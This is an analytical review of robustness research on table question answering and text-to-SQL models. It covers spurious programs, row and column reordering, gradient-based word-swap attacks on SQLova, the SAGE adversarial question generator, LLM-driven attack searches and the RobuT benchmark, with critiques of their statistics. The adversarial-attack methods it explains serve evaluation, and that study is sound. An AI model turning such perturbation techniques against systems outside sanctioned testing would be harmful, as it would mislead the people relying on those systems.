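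| Program: print the coach from the row with... | Original table | Rows in reverse order | 1999 wins raised from 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most wins (correct program) | Ortiz | Ortiz | Hall |
| the last position | Ortiz | Hall | Ortiz |
| the latest year | Ortiz | Ortiz | Ortiz |
| the fewest losses | Ortiz | Ortiz | Ortiz |

Changing one number exposes all three programs, while reversing the rows exposes only the last-row program. Reordering the rows at random would expose that program only half the time, because Ortiz coached two of the four seasons.

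Neural Programmer learns only from answers, and "Ortiz" appears in two cells. When an answer occurs more than once, training uses whichever matching cell the model already rates most probable. If the model picks the cell for the 2000 season, training rewards it for the correct name even though the row is wrong. Neelakantan and colleagues acknowledged that some correct answers came from programs that would fail on other tables.

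When the language of programs is rich, spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong reasoning, outnumber correct ones. Pasupat and Liang's search found about 25,000 programs per question that produced the right answer. In a sample they labelled by hand, an average of about 3,000 programs per question had the right meaning. A smaller search on *HiTab* (2021), a dataset of tables with nested headings, still found 6.12 programs per question that produced the right answer. Requiring each program to satisfy at least two further constraints reduced that to 2.13.

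Pasupat and Liang altered the tables to remove the spurious programs. They generated 30 variants of each table by redrawing the cells within every column, chose the five that best distinguished between the remaining programs, and asked crowd workers for the correct answers. Discarding programs that failed on any of these variants eliminated 92.1% of the spurious ones, but it also eliminated the correct group of programs in 9% of cases because of annotation errors and ambiguities.

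This filtering also improves ordinary accuracy. In *It was the training data pruning too!*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) retrained a stronger parser, by Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner, without the filtering, and its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Mudrakarta's team did not readjust the parser's other settings, but doubted that doing so would recover much of the loss.

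Mudrakarta and colleagues also ran Neural Programmer on Pasupat and Liang's altered tables, and its accuracy dropped from 33.5% to 23%. They call this a row-reordering attack, which isn't quite accurate because the altered tables contain new combinations of values and any column that was sorted stays sorted. In a medal table sorted by gold medals, the first row would still have the most, so the "first" shortcut would keep working. The test shows that many correct answers depended on the particular table, but not how many depended on row order. Mistakes in the crowd workers' answers may account for part of the drop.

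Later experiments found that the order of a table's rows affects performance even when their contents stay the same. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables, TAPEX fell from 56.9% to 45.7% and GPT-3 from 42.9% to 38.5%. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024), in *FREB-TQA*, point out that when a table is sorted, a model can answer comparison questions by simply picking the last row. Reordering columns as well as rows allows many more arrangements, and even the invented team's table has 576. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, used gradients to search for the most harmful arrangement and found ones that significantly reduced the performance of a wide range of current language models.

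Unlike Neural Programmer, language models can also recall an answer without using the table. Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, removed the table and kept the question, the reverse of the empty-question test. The larger models still answered 6% of WikiTableQuestions correctly, compared with 36% with the table. They answered only 1% of questions about financial reports correctly, which suggests that they remembered facts from Wikipedia.

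### Training on the cells as well as the answer

When many programs lead to the same answer, one solution is to tell the model which cells the answer should come from. *Adversarial TableQA* (Cho, Amplayo and colleagues, 2018) does this with a model called Neural Operator. For "How many wins did the team have after 1999?", the model would receive the answer, 12, and the positions of the cells containing 5 and 7. People can mark cells without knowing SQL, so this information is easier to collect than reference queries.

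Neural Operator builds the conditions of a question in steps. At each step it chooses a column, then a comparison such as "greater", then a value, and each choice depends on the one before. It then scores each cell by multiplying the probability of its row by the weight of its column, and applies an operation to the cells that score above 0.5. Training penalises both wrong cells and wrong answers.

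Cho and colleagues compared it with earlier systems on about 36,000 questions about baseball statistics, which they produced by paraphrasing 21 templates from baseball experts:

| System | Correct answer | Correct set of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Operator | 80.3% | 72.3% |
| Pasupat and Liang's parser | 64.4% | 58.4% |
| Neural Programmer | 32.4% | 22.9% |

At least 9.5 points of Neural Programmer's 32.4% accuracy came from the wrong cells, or about 29% of its correct answers. For Neural Operator, the figure is 8.0 points, or 10%. Cho and colleagues call that gap minimal, but the older parser's gap is just as small in relative terms, and that parser had no cell labels. However, the labels clearly helped Neural Operator's accuracy, raising it by 47%, which implies a score of about 55% without them.

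A model doesn't necessarily use the table cells it cites. *RSAT* (2026) trained small language models to cite table cells in their reasoning. After 1,000 training examples, their citations were almost always correctly formatted, but only about 22% were faithful to the reasoning they were supposed to support.

Cho and colleagues also tested the three systems on altered examples. Many of the baseball answers were 0, which is easy to get by chance. The value perturbation therefore changed numbers in the table that did not affect the answer and made zeros less common. The operation perturbation changed the operation in the question, for example from finding the largest value to finding the sum, and updated the answer to match.

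| System | Original accuracy | Values changed | Operation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Operator | 80.3% | 80.1% (−0.25%) | 80.1% (−0.25%) |
| Pasupat and Liang's parser | 64.4% | 62.6% (−2.80%) | 64.2% (−0.36%) |
| Neural Programmer | 32.4% | 31.2% (−3.70%) | 32.0% (−1.23%) |

The percentages in brackets are relative drops, all below 4%. The effect of changing values is probably larger than it looks, because the change affected only 12% of the test questions. If the accuracies cover the whole test set, Neural Programmer lost about 10 points on the altered questions, the older parser about 15 and Neural Operator fewer than 2. The operation perturbation affected 70% of the questions, so its drops are small even on the altered questions alone.

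One of the two tests changes the table, and the other asks a different question with a different answer, so neither rewords a question while keeping its meaning. Zhao and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues as observing "significant performance degradation" after a sentence-level change to the question, but the largest published drop from changing the question is 0.4 percentage points.

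## Generating adversarial questions by algorithm

Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote their misleading phrases by hand and tested them on a weak model. Zhu and colleagues used algorithms to find the wording and attacked SQLova, a much stronger system. SQLova uses a large version of BERT to process a WikiSQL question and the column headers, then fills each slot of the query by choosing among the possible entries.

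### Replacing a single word

An attacker needs to know how close SQLova is to a mistake while its query is still right. Zhu and colleagues measure this with an adversarial loss:

adversarial loss = −Σₗ log(1 − p(l | ŷ, t))

Here ŷ is the changed question, t is the list of column headers, and the sum runs over the correct entries l for the slots. If SQLova assigns the correct operation, SUM, a probability of 0.99, that slot adds 4.6 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, and a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. The attacker therefore looks for the question with the lowest loss.

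Testing every possible replacement would take too long. "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" has eight words, so with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are about 240,000 ways to change one of them, and each would need its own run of SQLova. The attacks estimate the effect from the gradient instead. *HotFlip* (2017) used this technique to swap characters and fool text classifiers, and Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, applied it to whole words in machine translation. The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line around the original word:

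change in loss ≈ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇ᵢ

The vector yᵢ represents the original word at position i, ŷᵢ represents its replacement, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that position. One pass through the model gives the gradients for all positions, and the estimate for each replacement then requires only multiplication. The attacker chooses the replacement with the most negative estimate.

A straight line is a good guide only over short distances. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the vector for "after" is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1):

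| Replacement for "after" | Vector | Distance from "after" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| since | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| before | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| downs | (−2, 1) | 3.2 | −7.0 |

"Downs" gets the best score largely because it is so far away, which is also where the estimate is least reliable.

Zhu and colleagues tested three versions of the attack that differ in the replacements they allow. The unconstrained version can use any word in the vocabulary, while the nearest-neighbour version can use only the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original word's. Michel and colleagues introduced this limit because close vectors often belong to related words and because the approximation is more accurate nearby. Related words can still be opposites, such as "before" and "after".

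The character-swap version misspells a word so that it no longer appears in the vocabulary. In the translation experiments, the program swapped two neighbouring letters inside the word, which would turn "after" into "atfer". If the word was too short, it repeated the last letter, which would turn "sum" into "summ". People can still read such words, but a system with a fixed vocabulary replaces them with its generic token for unknown words.

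For the running example, the unconstrained attack produced "What is the sum of wins downs 1999?" Nobody can tell which seasons this question is about, and the annotators judged it invalid. The attack failed because SQLova wrote the same query as before. If SQLova had switched to `Year < 1999`, the attack would have counted as a success even though the question has no right answer.

The nearest-neighbour attack replaced the question mark with "is", giving "What is the sum of wins after 1999 is". SQLova dropped SUM from its query, so the query would have listed the wins without adding them up. The annotators rejected this question too, although most readers would probably understand it. They may have based some of their judgements about meaning on grammar.

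Michel and colleagues had already applied a similar test to attacks on translation systems. They counted an attack as successful if it damaged the translation more than the original sentence. Only character swaps passed consistently, but the similarity score compares sequences of letters, so it tends to favour misspellings.

### How SAGE writes a question

To get questions that people would accept, Zhu and colleagues built SAGE (Semantically valid Adversarial GEnerator), a neural network that writes a whole new question. SAGE takes the SQL query, `SELECT SUM(Wins) WHERE Year > 1999`, as input because the query specifies the meaning that the question has to keep. SAGE can therefore change the sentence structure, which a one-word edit cannot do.

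A program first replaces the values in the query's conditions with numbered placeholders. SAGE writes a placeholder instead of a value such as 1999, and the value is put back afterwards. This prevents a common failure in which the question loses its year and becomes invalid. The placeholders protect only the values, so SAGE can still get the operation, the column or the comparison wrong. They also hide the wording of the values, which can make the finished question ungrammatical. One WikiSQL table lists an opponent as "at South Carolina", and an early version of the generator produced "the game against at South Carolina".

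An encoder then reads the query and computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution. SAGE draws a random vector z from this distribution, and a decoder turns z into a question one word at a time. An ordinary encoder would assign one fixed vector to each query, and the decoder might write nonsense when a new query's vector fell between those it had seen in training. Random draws give the decoder practice with the space in between. The loss for this part is:

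writing loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | earlier words, z, query) + λ · D

The sum trains the decoder to reproduce the original question. D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far the vectors as a group are from a standard normal distribution. λ sets the weight of D. Keeping D small leaves fewer gaps between the vectors.

The next part rewards similarity in meaning. SAGE generates several candidate questions for each query, and a scorer called SIMILE compares each with the original question, using sentence vectors learned from a large collection of paraphrases. The similarity loss is the average of 1 − SIMILE over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. Moving the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers it to 0.18, so training favours the closer paraphrase.

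Finally, SQLova reads the candidates and returns the adversarial loss. SAGE needs the gradient of this loss to learn which words cause trouble, but the gradient cannot pass through the choice of a word. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the gradient is zero. Gumbel-Softmax gets around this by replacing the abrupt choice with a smooth one:

pᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

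The decoder's original probability for word i is πᵢ, gᵢ is random noise, and τ controls how close the result is to choosing a single word. Without noise, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. SQLova still receives real words, and only the gradient calculation uses the smooth version.

Training minimises the three losses together:

total loss = writing loss + 0.8 × similarity loss + 0.1 × adversarial loss

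Zhu and colleagues sum the adversarial loss over all the candidates for a query, and they chose the two weights by comparing automatic scores on development data. They also tested versions of the generator with only some of the parts:

| Generator | Questions with all values | Judged valid | Average fluency rank (1 is best) | Query flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic generator | 69.0% | 78.7% | 2.99 | 12.62% |
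| + placeholders | 99.4% | 89.3% | 2.56 | 8.98% |
| + random vector | 98.9% | 88.7% | 2.42 | 8.37% |
| + similarity reward | 99.5% | 90.3% | 2.61 | 7.76% |
| + adversarial loss (SAGE) | 99.1% | 78.7% | 2.71 | 17.61% |

The placeholders account for nearly all the improvement in validity. The similarity reward added 1.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 100 questions per generator. SIMILE scores are also a poor measure of validity across different kinds of attack. The unconstrained attack averaged 87.4 and SAGE averaged 82.4, yet people found only 20.3% of the unconstrained attack's questions valid.

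### Does SAGE produce the most real adversarial questions?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that SAGE generates more "real" adversarial questions than any of the alternatives. A real adversarial question must be valid and make SQLova fail, but they measured the two properties separately. They calculated flip rates on the WikiSQL test set and had three annotators judge the validity of 100 questions from each attack.

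| Attack | Query flip rate | Answer flip rate | Judged valid | Query flip rate × validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 49.46% | 41.23% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 23.80% | 18.23% | 64.0% | 15.2% |
| Character swap | 26.10% | 22.09% | not tested | unknown |
| SAGE | 17.61% | 14.46% | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| SAGE without adversarial loss | 7.76% | 6.14% | 90.3% | 7.0% |

Both flip rates are fractions of all generated questions, and a question that has lost a required value cannot count as a flip. For a fair comparison, the single-word attacks also used placeholders. Without them, the unconstrained attack's query flip rate was only 24.47%. The answer flip rates are lower than the query flip rates because a wrong query sometimes returns the right answer.

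If validity and flipping were independent, the last column would give the share of questions that are both valid and harmful, and the nearest-neighbour attack would be 1.4 points ahead of SAGE. That gap is well within the sampling error, so it doesn't show which attack is better, but it doesn't support the claim that SAGE is best either.

The two properties are unlikely to be independent. A question whose meaning has changed should produce a different query, so invalid questions are probably overrepresented among the flips, which would make the products too high. The published rates are compatible with a true share of 0 to 17.6% for SAGE and 0 to 23.8% for the nearest-neighbour attack. SAGE's invalid questions, 21.3% of the total, could account for all of its flips.

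Adding the adversarial loss increased query flips by 9.85 percentage points, but it also increased invalid questions by 11.6 points, so SAGE may have learned to flip SQLova's queries largely by changing the question's meaning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that flipping queries and keeping questions valid are not perfectly aligned goals. They print one flipped question that most of their annotators accepted, so at least some of SAGE's successes are genuine, but they don't report a flip rate for the questions that people judged valid.

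The comparison also lacks a human test of character swaps. That attack flipped more queries than SAGE, and if people accepted just 54% of its misspelled questions, the product of its flip rate and acceptance rate would exceed SAGE's. SAGE has a clearer advantage in wording. The annotators ranked its questions as more fluent than those of the nearest-neighbour attack (2.71 against 3.39, where lower is better), and its new sentence structures are closer to how another person might ask the question.

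### Automatic changes without a target

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, supplied the measurement that the SAGE experiment lacks, although for different systems. Their parsers translate questions about geography, flights and jobs into formal queries. Instead of using gradients, they applied general-purpose rewriting tools and showed the results to crowd workers. They kept a rewording if at least two of three workers said that the meaning was the same, then measured how often it broke a correct parse. For the geography questions, the results for three parsers were:

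| Change | Rewordings kept (all three subjects) | Correct parses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing content words | 83% | 19–23% |
| Translating into another language and back | 82% | 36–43% |
| Reordering the sentence | 61% | 46–62% |

Valid rewordings can greatly reduce a parser's accuracy even when they are not optimised against it. However, these parsers were much weaker than SQLova, with only 600 geography questions to learn from, and the scoring required an exact match with the reference query. Some of the rewordings that passed were barely English, such as "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi".

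Huang and colleagues assumed that changes to function words rarely affect meaning, so they did not ask the workers to check them. That assumption is risky for database questions because one of their methods replaces every function word with a random one, which could turn a flight "from Toronto" into a flight "to Toronto".

Hand-written rules give more control. *MT-Teql* (Ma and Wang, 2020) borrows a method from software testing that needs no reference answers. A tester who doesn't know the sine of a number can still check that sin(x) equals sin(π − x). Similarly, a tester can check that a text-to-SQL system writes the same query for "What is the age of all singers?" and "Tell me what is the age of all singers?" The rules add, remove or replace such opening phrases, or swap words for the same operation, such as "mean" and "average".

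Across five systems, adding an opening phrase to the question changed the system's query in 5.3% of tests on average, and swapping operation words changed it in 23.3%. Some of those swaps are ambiguous. Ma and Wang use "the amount of" for both a sum and a count because people use it for both, so a system that changes its query may have interpreted the new question reasonably. The method also misses cases where a system produces the same wrong query for both versions of the question.

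Simple changes still affect recent language models. In *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 200 Spider questions and tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the models wrote a query in one pass, random typos and translation did the most harm. On a harder set of 135 questions, where the models could explore the database and revise their queries, changes in grammar and wording hurt more than typos. The two sets differ too much to show that working in several steps caused the shift. Some of the grammatical changes also put the question into the future tense, so that it is about something the database cannot yet contain.

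### Language models as attackers

Language models can vary a whole sentence, as SAGE does, without special training. In *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used one to produce specific kinds of rewording. They collected 500 paraphrases from crowd workers and sorted the 270 that kept the meaning into nine categories, such as replacing a column name with a synonym. They then gave the language model OPT-66B five examples from a category, a new question and the SQL terms whose wording it should change. It wrote 20 paraphrases per question. A second model removed those that changed the meaning, a set of rules removed those in the wrong category, and people who knew SQL reviewed the rest.

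The expert reviewers accepted 63% of the machine's paraphrases and 54% of the crowd workers'. The model wasn't necessarily better at paraphrasing, because two filters had already removed its worst attempts, and the workers' paraphrases hadn't gone through those filters. The reviewers also accepted at least one faulty paraphrase. An example printed by Chang and colleagues rewords a request to "Find all airlines" with at least 10 flights as "Show the number of airlines", which asks for a count instead of a list.

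Later generators produce far more questions. Sahitaj, Nilles and colleagues (2025) used two language models to write 77,292 attacks, 36 for each of 2,147 Spider questions. They found that synonyms lowered the performance of three versions of Llama 3 8B more than any other type of attack. Other generators, including the one in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), use language models to write paraphrases from the reference SQL query. SAGE also starts from that query.

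*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question, given the reference query and the database's structure, and ranked them by how much their grammar differed from the original. On Spider, each of six models lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the most distant paraphrases. On BIRD, which is almost five years newer, accuracy hardly changed. Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen Spider's questions in training. Another possible reason is that GPT-5, which could see the correct query, made some of BIRD's less clear questions easier to understand.

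Even a strong generator produces some invalid paraphrases. People who checked 100 of the Spider paraphrases judged a little over 85% equivalent to the original. *SQLStructEval* (2026) uses a more specific check than overall similarity. Its reviewers reject a paraphrase if it changes the selected columns, operation, comparison, sort order or result limit, adds or drops a condition, or makes the question ambiguous. Changing "after 1999" to "since 1999" would fail this check.

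*Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most aggressive of these systems, which learns from its successful attacks. It is also called SAGE but is unrelated to the earlier system of that name. It sees only the target's output and starts from questions the target answers correctly. A language model proposes what might confuse the target, looks up five related weaknesses in a stored list, and rewrites the question or alters the database's structure. A checker, also a language model, decides whether the correct answer is still the same. If the target then fails, the system adds a general description of the failure to the list for use in later attempts.

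This search exposed failures on an average of 77% of the initially correct BIRD questions and 58% of the Spider questions, across three open models. These rates are not comparable with the 17.61% from WikiSQL because the earlier SAGE wrote one question per query and did not change the table, whereas the newer system keeps trying until it finds a failure. Its settings seem to allow up to 21 attempts per question, with three ideas each tried in one way in the first round and in three ways in each of the next two. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, 21 attempts would expose failures on 78% of the questions.

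Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a mistake by the checker will be counted as a failure by the target. Suppose that 1% of attempts change the correct answer without the checker detecting it, and that the target answers every reworded question correctly. After 21 attempts per question, the search would still report a failure on 19% of the questions. Wang and colleagues tested the checker against human judgements and another model, but a search that stops at the first failure will tend to find the checker's remaining errors.

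Letting the list of weaknesses grow seems to help. The search exposed failures on 69–84% of the BIRD questions with a growing list, compared with 46–54% with a fixed list taken from earlier research. With the growing list, the search also needed fewer attempts to find each distinct weakness, so the advantage doesn't come only from trying more often.

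## Paraphrases written by people: the RobuT benchmark

Zhao and colleagues had people write the rewordings for the RobuT benchmark. When a program writes them, someone still has to find the ones that change the meaning. Fifteen graduate students spent about 30 days altering questions and tables from the development sets of WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA. A development set contains the questions set aside for checking models while they are being built.

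Of RobuT's ten types of change, two alter the column headers, five alter the rows or columns, two reword the question, and one combines changes of different kinds. Zhao and colleagues report 143,477 human-annotated pairs of original and altered examples, but their counts for the three datasets add up to 138,149, including 12,036 unaltered questions. Of the other 126,113 pairs, 52,601 come from shuffling rows or columns at random, which takes no human judgement. Only 15,782 pairs, about one in eight, test a reworded question on its own.

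### What the annotators changed

For word-level paraphrases, the annotators replaced key words in the question. Zhao and colleagues later sorted these replacements into three kinds, so that they could have a language model write similar questions for training:

| Word replaced | Original | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Operation indicator | "How many cities are above 1 million in population" | "What is the quantity of cities..." |
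| Column indicator | "Who had more points, Takaji Mori or Junji Kwano?" | "Who performed better..." |
| Value indicator | "How many districts were created in the 1900's?" | "...in the twentieth century?" |

The answer to "What is the quantity of" is still a count, but the other two examples are less clearly valid. "Performed better" means "had more points" only if the table has no other measure of performance. The twentieth century strictly runs from 1901 to 2000, so a district created in 1900 could change the answer.

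For sentence-level paraphrases, the annotators changed the sentence structure by removing redundant words, turning questions into requests, or rewriting more freely. These changes can also introduce ambiguity. For example, a question about the first game that Kansas State won by double digits was reworded to ask for the date "when Kansas State won the first game by double digits", which could mean the first game of the season.

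RobuT omits filler phrases, one of the most damaging kinds of rewording known at the time. Zhao and colleagues left them out because they thought added noise would change a question's meaning, but a filler phrase such as Mudrakarta's "in not a lot of words" can leave the meaning unchanged.

To check quality, two evaluators rated 100 examples of each type from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). On average, they rated 96% of the word-level paraphrases and 94% of the sentence-level ones 4 or higher. Zhao and colleagues don't say how much the ratings depended on whether a paraphrase kept the question's meaning, so a high rating doesn't show that the original answer is still correct.

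### Writing against a model

The annotators could see the predictions of TaBERT-small, a small BERT-based model trained on table questions, and had to look for paraphrases that could change its answer.

This method comes from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), which used it for questions about paragraphs of text. A worker wrote a question and marked the answer in the paragraph, then a model tried to answer the question. If the model answered correctly, the worker tried again. Workers beat BiDAF, an older neural network, 59% of the time and RoBERTa, a stronger model, 44% of the time.

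Questions that defeat one model may be much easier for another. BiDAF got no exact matches on the questions that annotators had written against it, because only questions it failed were kept. RoBERTa matched the reference answer on 58.2% of the same questions, not far below the human score of 62.6%. Retraining a model on the same data from a different random starting point raised its score from zero to between 12% and 19%, depending on the model. Some of the weaknesses that annotators find are therefore specific to a single training run.

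Choosing questions because a model fails on them can also select bad questions. Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each question. At least one gave the original answer to 88% of the questions written to fool BiDAF, but only 83% of those written to fool RoBERTa. They discarded the rest from their test sets. Zhao and colleagues publish no comparable check for RobuT.

The model used to select hard examples can also affect how models compare. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding datasets to keep only the examples that were hard for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 models. Almost every model dropped in the ranking on the set filtered against itself, and none rose. On the two datasets that record individual annotators' labels, filtering against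 stronger models also left more examples that people had disagreed about.

RobuT's selection was less strict, since people wrote the questions and TaBERT-small, the model they were trying to fool, was weak. But TaBERT, TAPAS and TableFormer (a version of TAPAS designed to be less sensitive to row and column order) are all built on BERT, so RobuT may exaggerate the weaknesses of TAPAS and TableFormer compared with those of other models.

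### The cost of rewording

Zhao and colleagues tested these two models along with TAPEX and OmniTab, which is TAPEX with further training on natural and synthetic questions. They fine-tuned all four, meaning that they trained them further on each dataset's own questions. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, received only two worked examples in its prompt. The table gives the drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

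| Model | WikiTableQuestions: word / sentence | WikiSQL: word / sentence | SQA: word / sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 7.0 / 4.5 | 23.8 / 12.6 | 5.9 / 5.3 |
| TableFormer | 6.8 / 5.6 | 25.1 / 12.3 | not reported |
| TAPEX | 5.5 / 5.3 | 21.6 / 12.9 | 5.4 / 6.1 |
| OmniTab | 3.9 / 2.8 | 20.4 / 10.5 | not reported |
| GPT-3 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 4.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.3 |

Word-level changes on WikiSQL caused the largest drops, with the fine-tuned models losing 20 to 25 points. The models started from a higher accuracy on WikiSQL (82–86%) than on WikiTableQuestions, so they had more correct answers to lose, but they also lost a larger share of them. Their robustness accuracy was 67–73% on WikiSQL and 78–87% on WikiTableQuestions. WikiSQL's questions began as templates filled with column names and values, so many probably still contain the exact words in the table, and replacing one of those words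 removes a strong clue.

The questions chosen for rewording were also harder than average. TableFormer answered 85.8% of the full WikiSQL development set correctly, but only 76.8% of the original versions of the questions chosen for sentence-level paraphrase. This may be because annotators found it easier to change TaBERT's answers to difficult questions. The drops in accuracy are therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user's wording would cause a mistake.

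### Changes to the table

Wording is only one of several weaknesses that RobuT exposes. On WikiTableQuestions, some changes to the table did more damage than the paraphrases, again in percentage points:

| Change | TAPAS | TableFormer | TAPEX | OmniTab | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words replaced | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Headers replaced by synonyms | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
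| Headers abbreviated | 8.3 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Rows shuffled | 7.4 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Columns extended | 8.4 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.7 |

TAPEX and OmniTab lost at least twice as much from shuffled rows as from replaced question words. Zhao and colleagues noticed that questions in WikiTableQuestions often draw on the first three or last two rows of the table. A model trained on them may learn to rely on those rows, which could explain the larger loss from shuffling. TableFormer's design made it almost unaffected by shuffling, but it lost nearly as much as TAPAS when the annotators replaced words in the question.

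Some of the drop in accuracy on extended columns probably comes from harder calculation rather than confusion about the new headers. For these tables, the annotators replaced a column with several that together carry the same information, such as "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score" for "Score". If someone split the invented team's Wins column into home wins and away wins, the total after 1999 would still be 12, but a system would have to add cells from two columns. TAPAS can select cells from only one column, so it could not calculate the total even if it interpreted the question correctly.

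Extended columns were even more damaging on WikiSQL. The fine-tuned models lost 35 to 39 points, and GPT-3 fell from 80.2% to 55.5%. (The published drop of 34.7 points for GPT-3 is a subtraction error, and the correct figure is 24.7.)

Zhou and colleagues, who built the FREB-TQA benchmark, criticise RobuT for mixing questions that only require finding a cell and questions that also require a calculation, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong cells or made a mistake in the calculation.

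### Are large language models more robust?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that large language models are more robust than fine-tuned table models. GPT-3's accuracy dropped the least in every rewording test, but the evidence is much stronger on WikiSQL than on WikiTableQuestions.

GPT-3 was tested on only 200 questions for each type of change. With the word-level changes on WikiTableQuestions, it gained about three correct answers and lost five. The net drop of 0.9 points has a sampling error of roughly plus or minus 3 points, so the 3.9 points that OmniTab lost is just outside the range. By the same calculation, GPT-3 lost no more than about 8 points on WikiSQL, while every fine-tuned model lost more than 20, a gap too large to be explained by the small sample.

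Some of GPT-3's answers may have changed because of randomness from its temperature setting rather than the wording. On average, though, random changes produce as many gains as losses. Across the four tests on WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL, GPT-3 lost about 29 correct answers and gained about 13. The difference of 16, or 2% of the 800 questions, is a better estimate of how much rewording hurt accuracy than the 29 losses.

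Faulty paraphrases could explain some of the errors here as well. Replacing words in WikiTableQuestions changed 2.6% of all GPT-3's answers from right to wrong, without subtracting those that went from wrong to right. If the 4% of word-level paraphrases that scored below 4 had all changed the question's meaning, they could account for all of these losses, but for less than half of TAPAS's, which came to 10.1%.

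A more serious objection is that the annotators were trying to fool TaBERT-small, which is a different kind of model from GPT-3. TaBERT-small and the four table models were all fine-tuned for table questions, and Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches models shortcuts. A wording that breaks one of TaBERT's shortcuts may well break the same shortcut in TAPAS, while GPT-3 may never have learned it. GPT-3 might do worse on paraphrases written by people who could see its answers as they wrote, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

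The way the paraphrases were selected can't explain all of GPT-3's advantage, because GPT-3 also lost fewer points when annotators replaced the headers with synonyms, which they chose without trying to fool a model. On WikiSQL, these synonyms lowered GPT-3's score by 3.6 points and the fine-tuned models' scores by 11.6 to 19.0. But when the annotators extended the columns in WikiSQL, GPT-3 kept 56.4% of its correct answers, about the same as the fine-tuned models.

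Some of GPT-3's stability may also come from memorization. All three datasets use Wikipedia tables, and a model that has memorized an answer can give it without understanding the new wording. Bhandari and colleagues tested other language models by replacing the answer in the table with a different but plausible value, such as "Beijing" for "Bangkok, Thailand". The larger models' accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell by about 14 points, so they did not always answer from the table. They may have memorized some of the original answers, although the unexpected values could also have caused errors.

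Although GPT-3 was more robust, it wasn't always more accurate than OmniTab. After the word-level changes to WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3 answered 40.3% of questions correctly, compared with 54.1% for OmniTab. On WikiSQL, GPT-3 went from 8.4 points behind OmniTab before the changes to 7.9 points ahead after them (72.2% against 64.3%).

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 answered 42.9% of the unaltered WikiTableQuestions development set correctly, and the best fine-tuned model answered 61.0%. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81–88% on a selection of clean tables from the same dataset, given as text. When the tables were damaged, for example by misaligned columns, accuracy fell to 61–79%.

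Row order also affects some newer models. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked GPT-5 Mini to find the rows with errors that could affect an answer. It found all of them in 60.6% of cases when they were near the end of the table, but only 43.9% when near the beginning. Both experiments left the wording of the questions unchanged, so they don't show how these models would handle RobuT's paraphrases.

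## Matching question words to database columns and values

RobuT's word-level test mixed replacements for operation words, column words and values, so its scores don't show which kind reduced performance most. Text-to-SQL researchers have tested the three kinds separately. Much of their work concerns schema linking, which means matching question words to database columns and values, because many systems did this by comparing strings.

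### How a system finds the right column

IRNet, the system in *Towards Complex Text-to-SQL in Cross-Domain Database with Intermediate Representation* (2019), looks for matches before its neural network processes the question. It compares every run of one to six words in the question with the table and column names in the database. A run that equals a column name is an exact match. A run that covers only part of a name, such as "title" for a column called "book title", is a partial match. According to *An Investigation Between Schema Linking and Text-to-SQL Performance* (2021), IRNet tries longer runs first and chooses the column when a run matches both a table and a column.

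Wang, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *RAT-SQL*, kept this search, with runs of up to five words, and added a search of the cells. The database looks up each question word, and if the word occurs in a column, the model receives a link between the two. For "What is the sum of wins after 1999?", the two searches would find:

| Question word | Link |
|---|---|
| wins | exact match with the column name Wins |
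| 1999 | value that occurs in Year |
| all other words | none |

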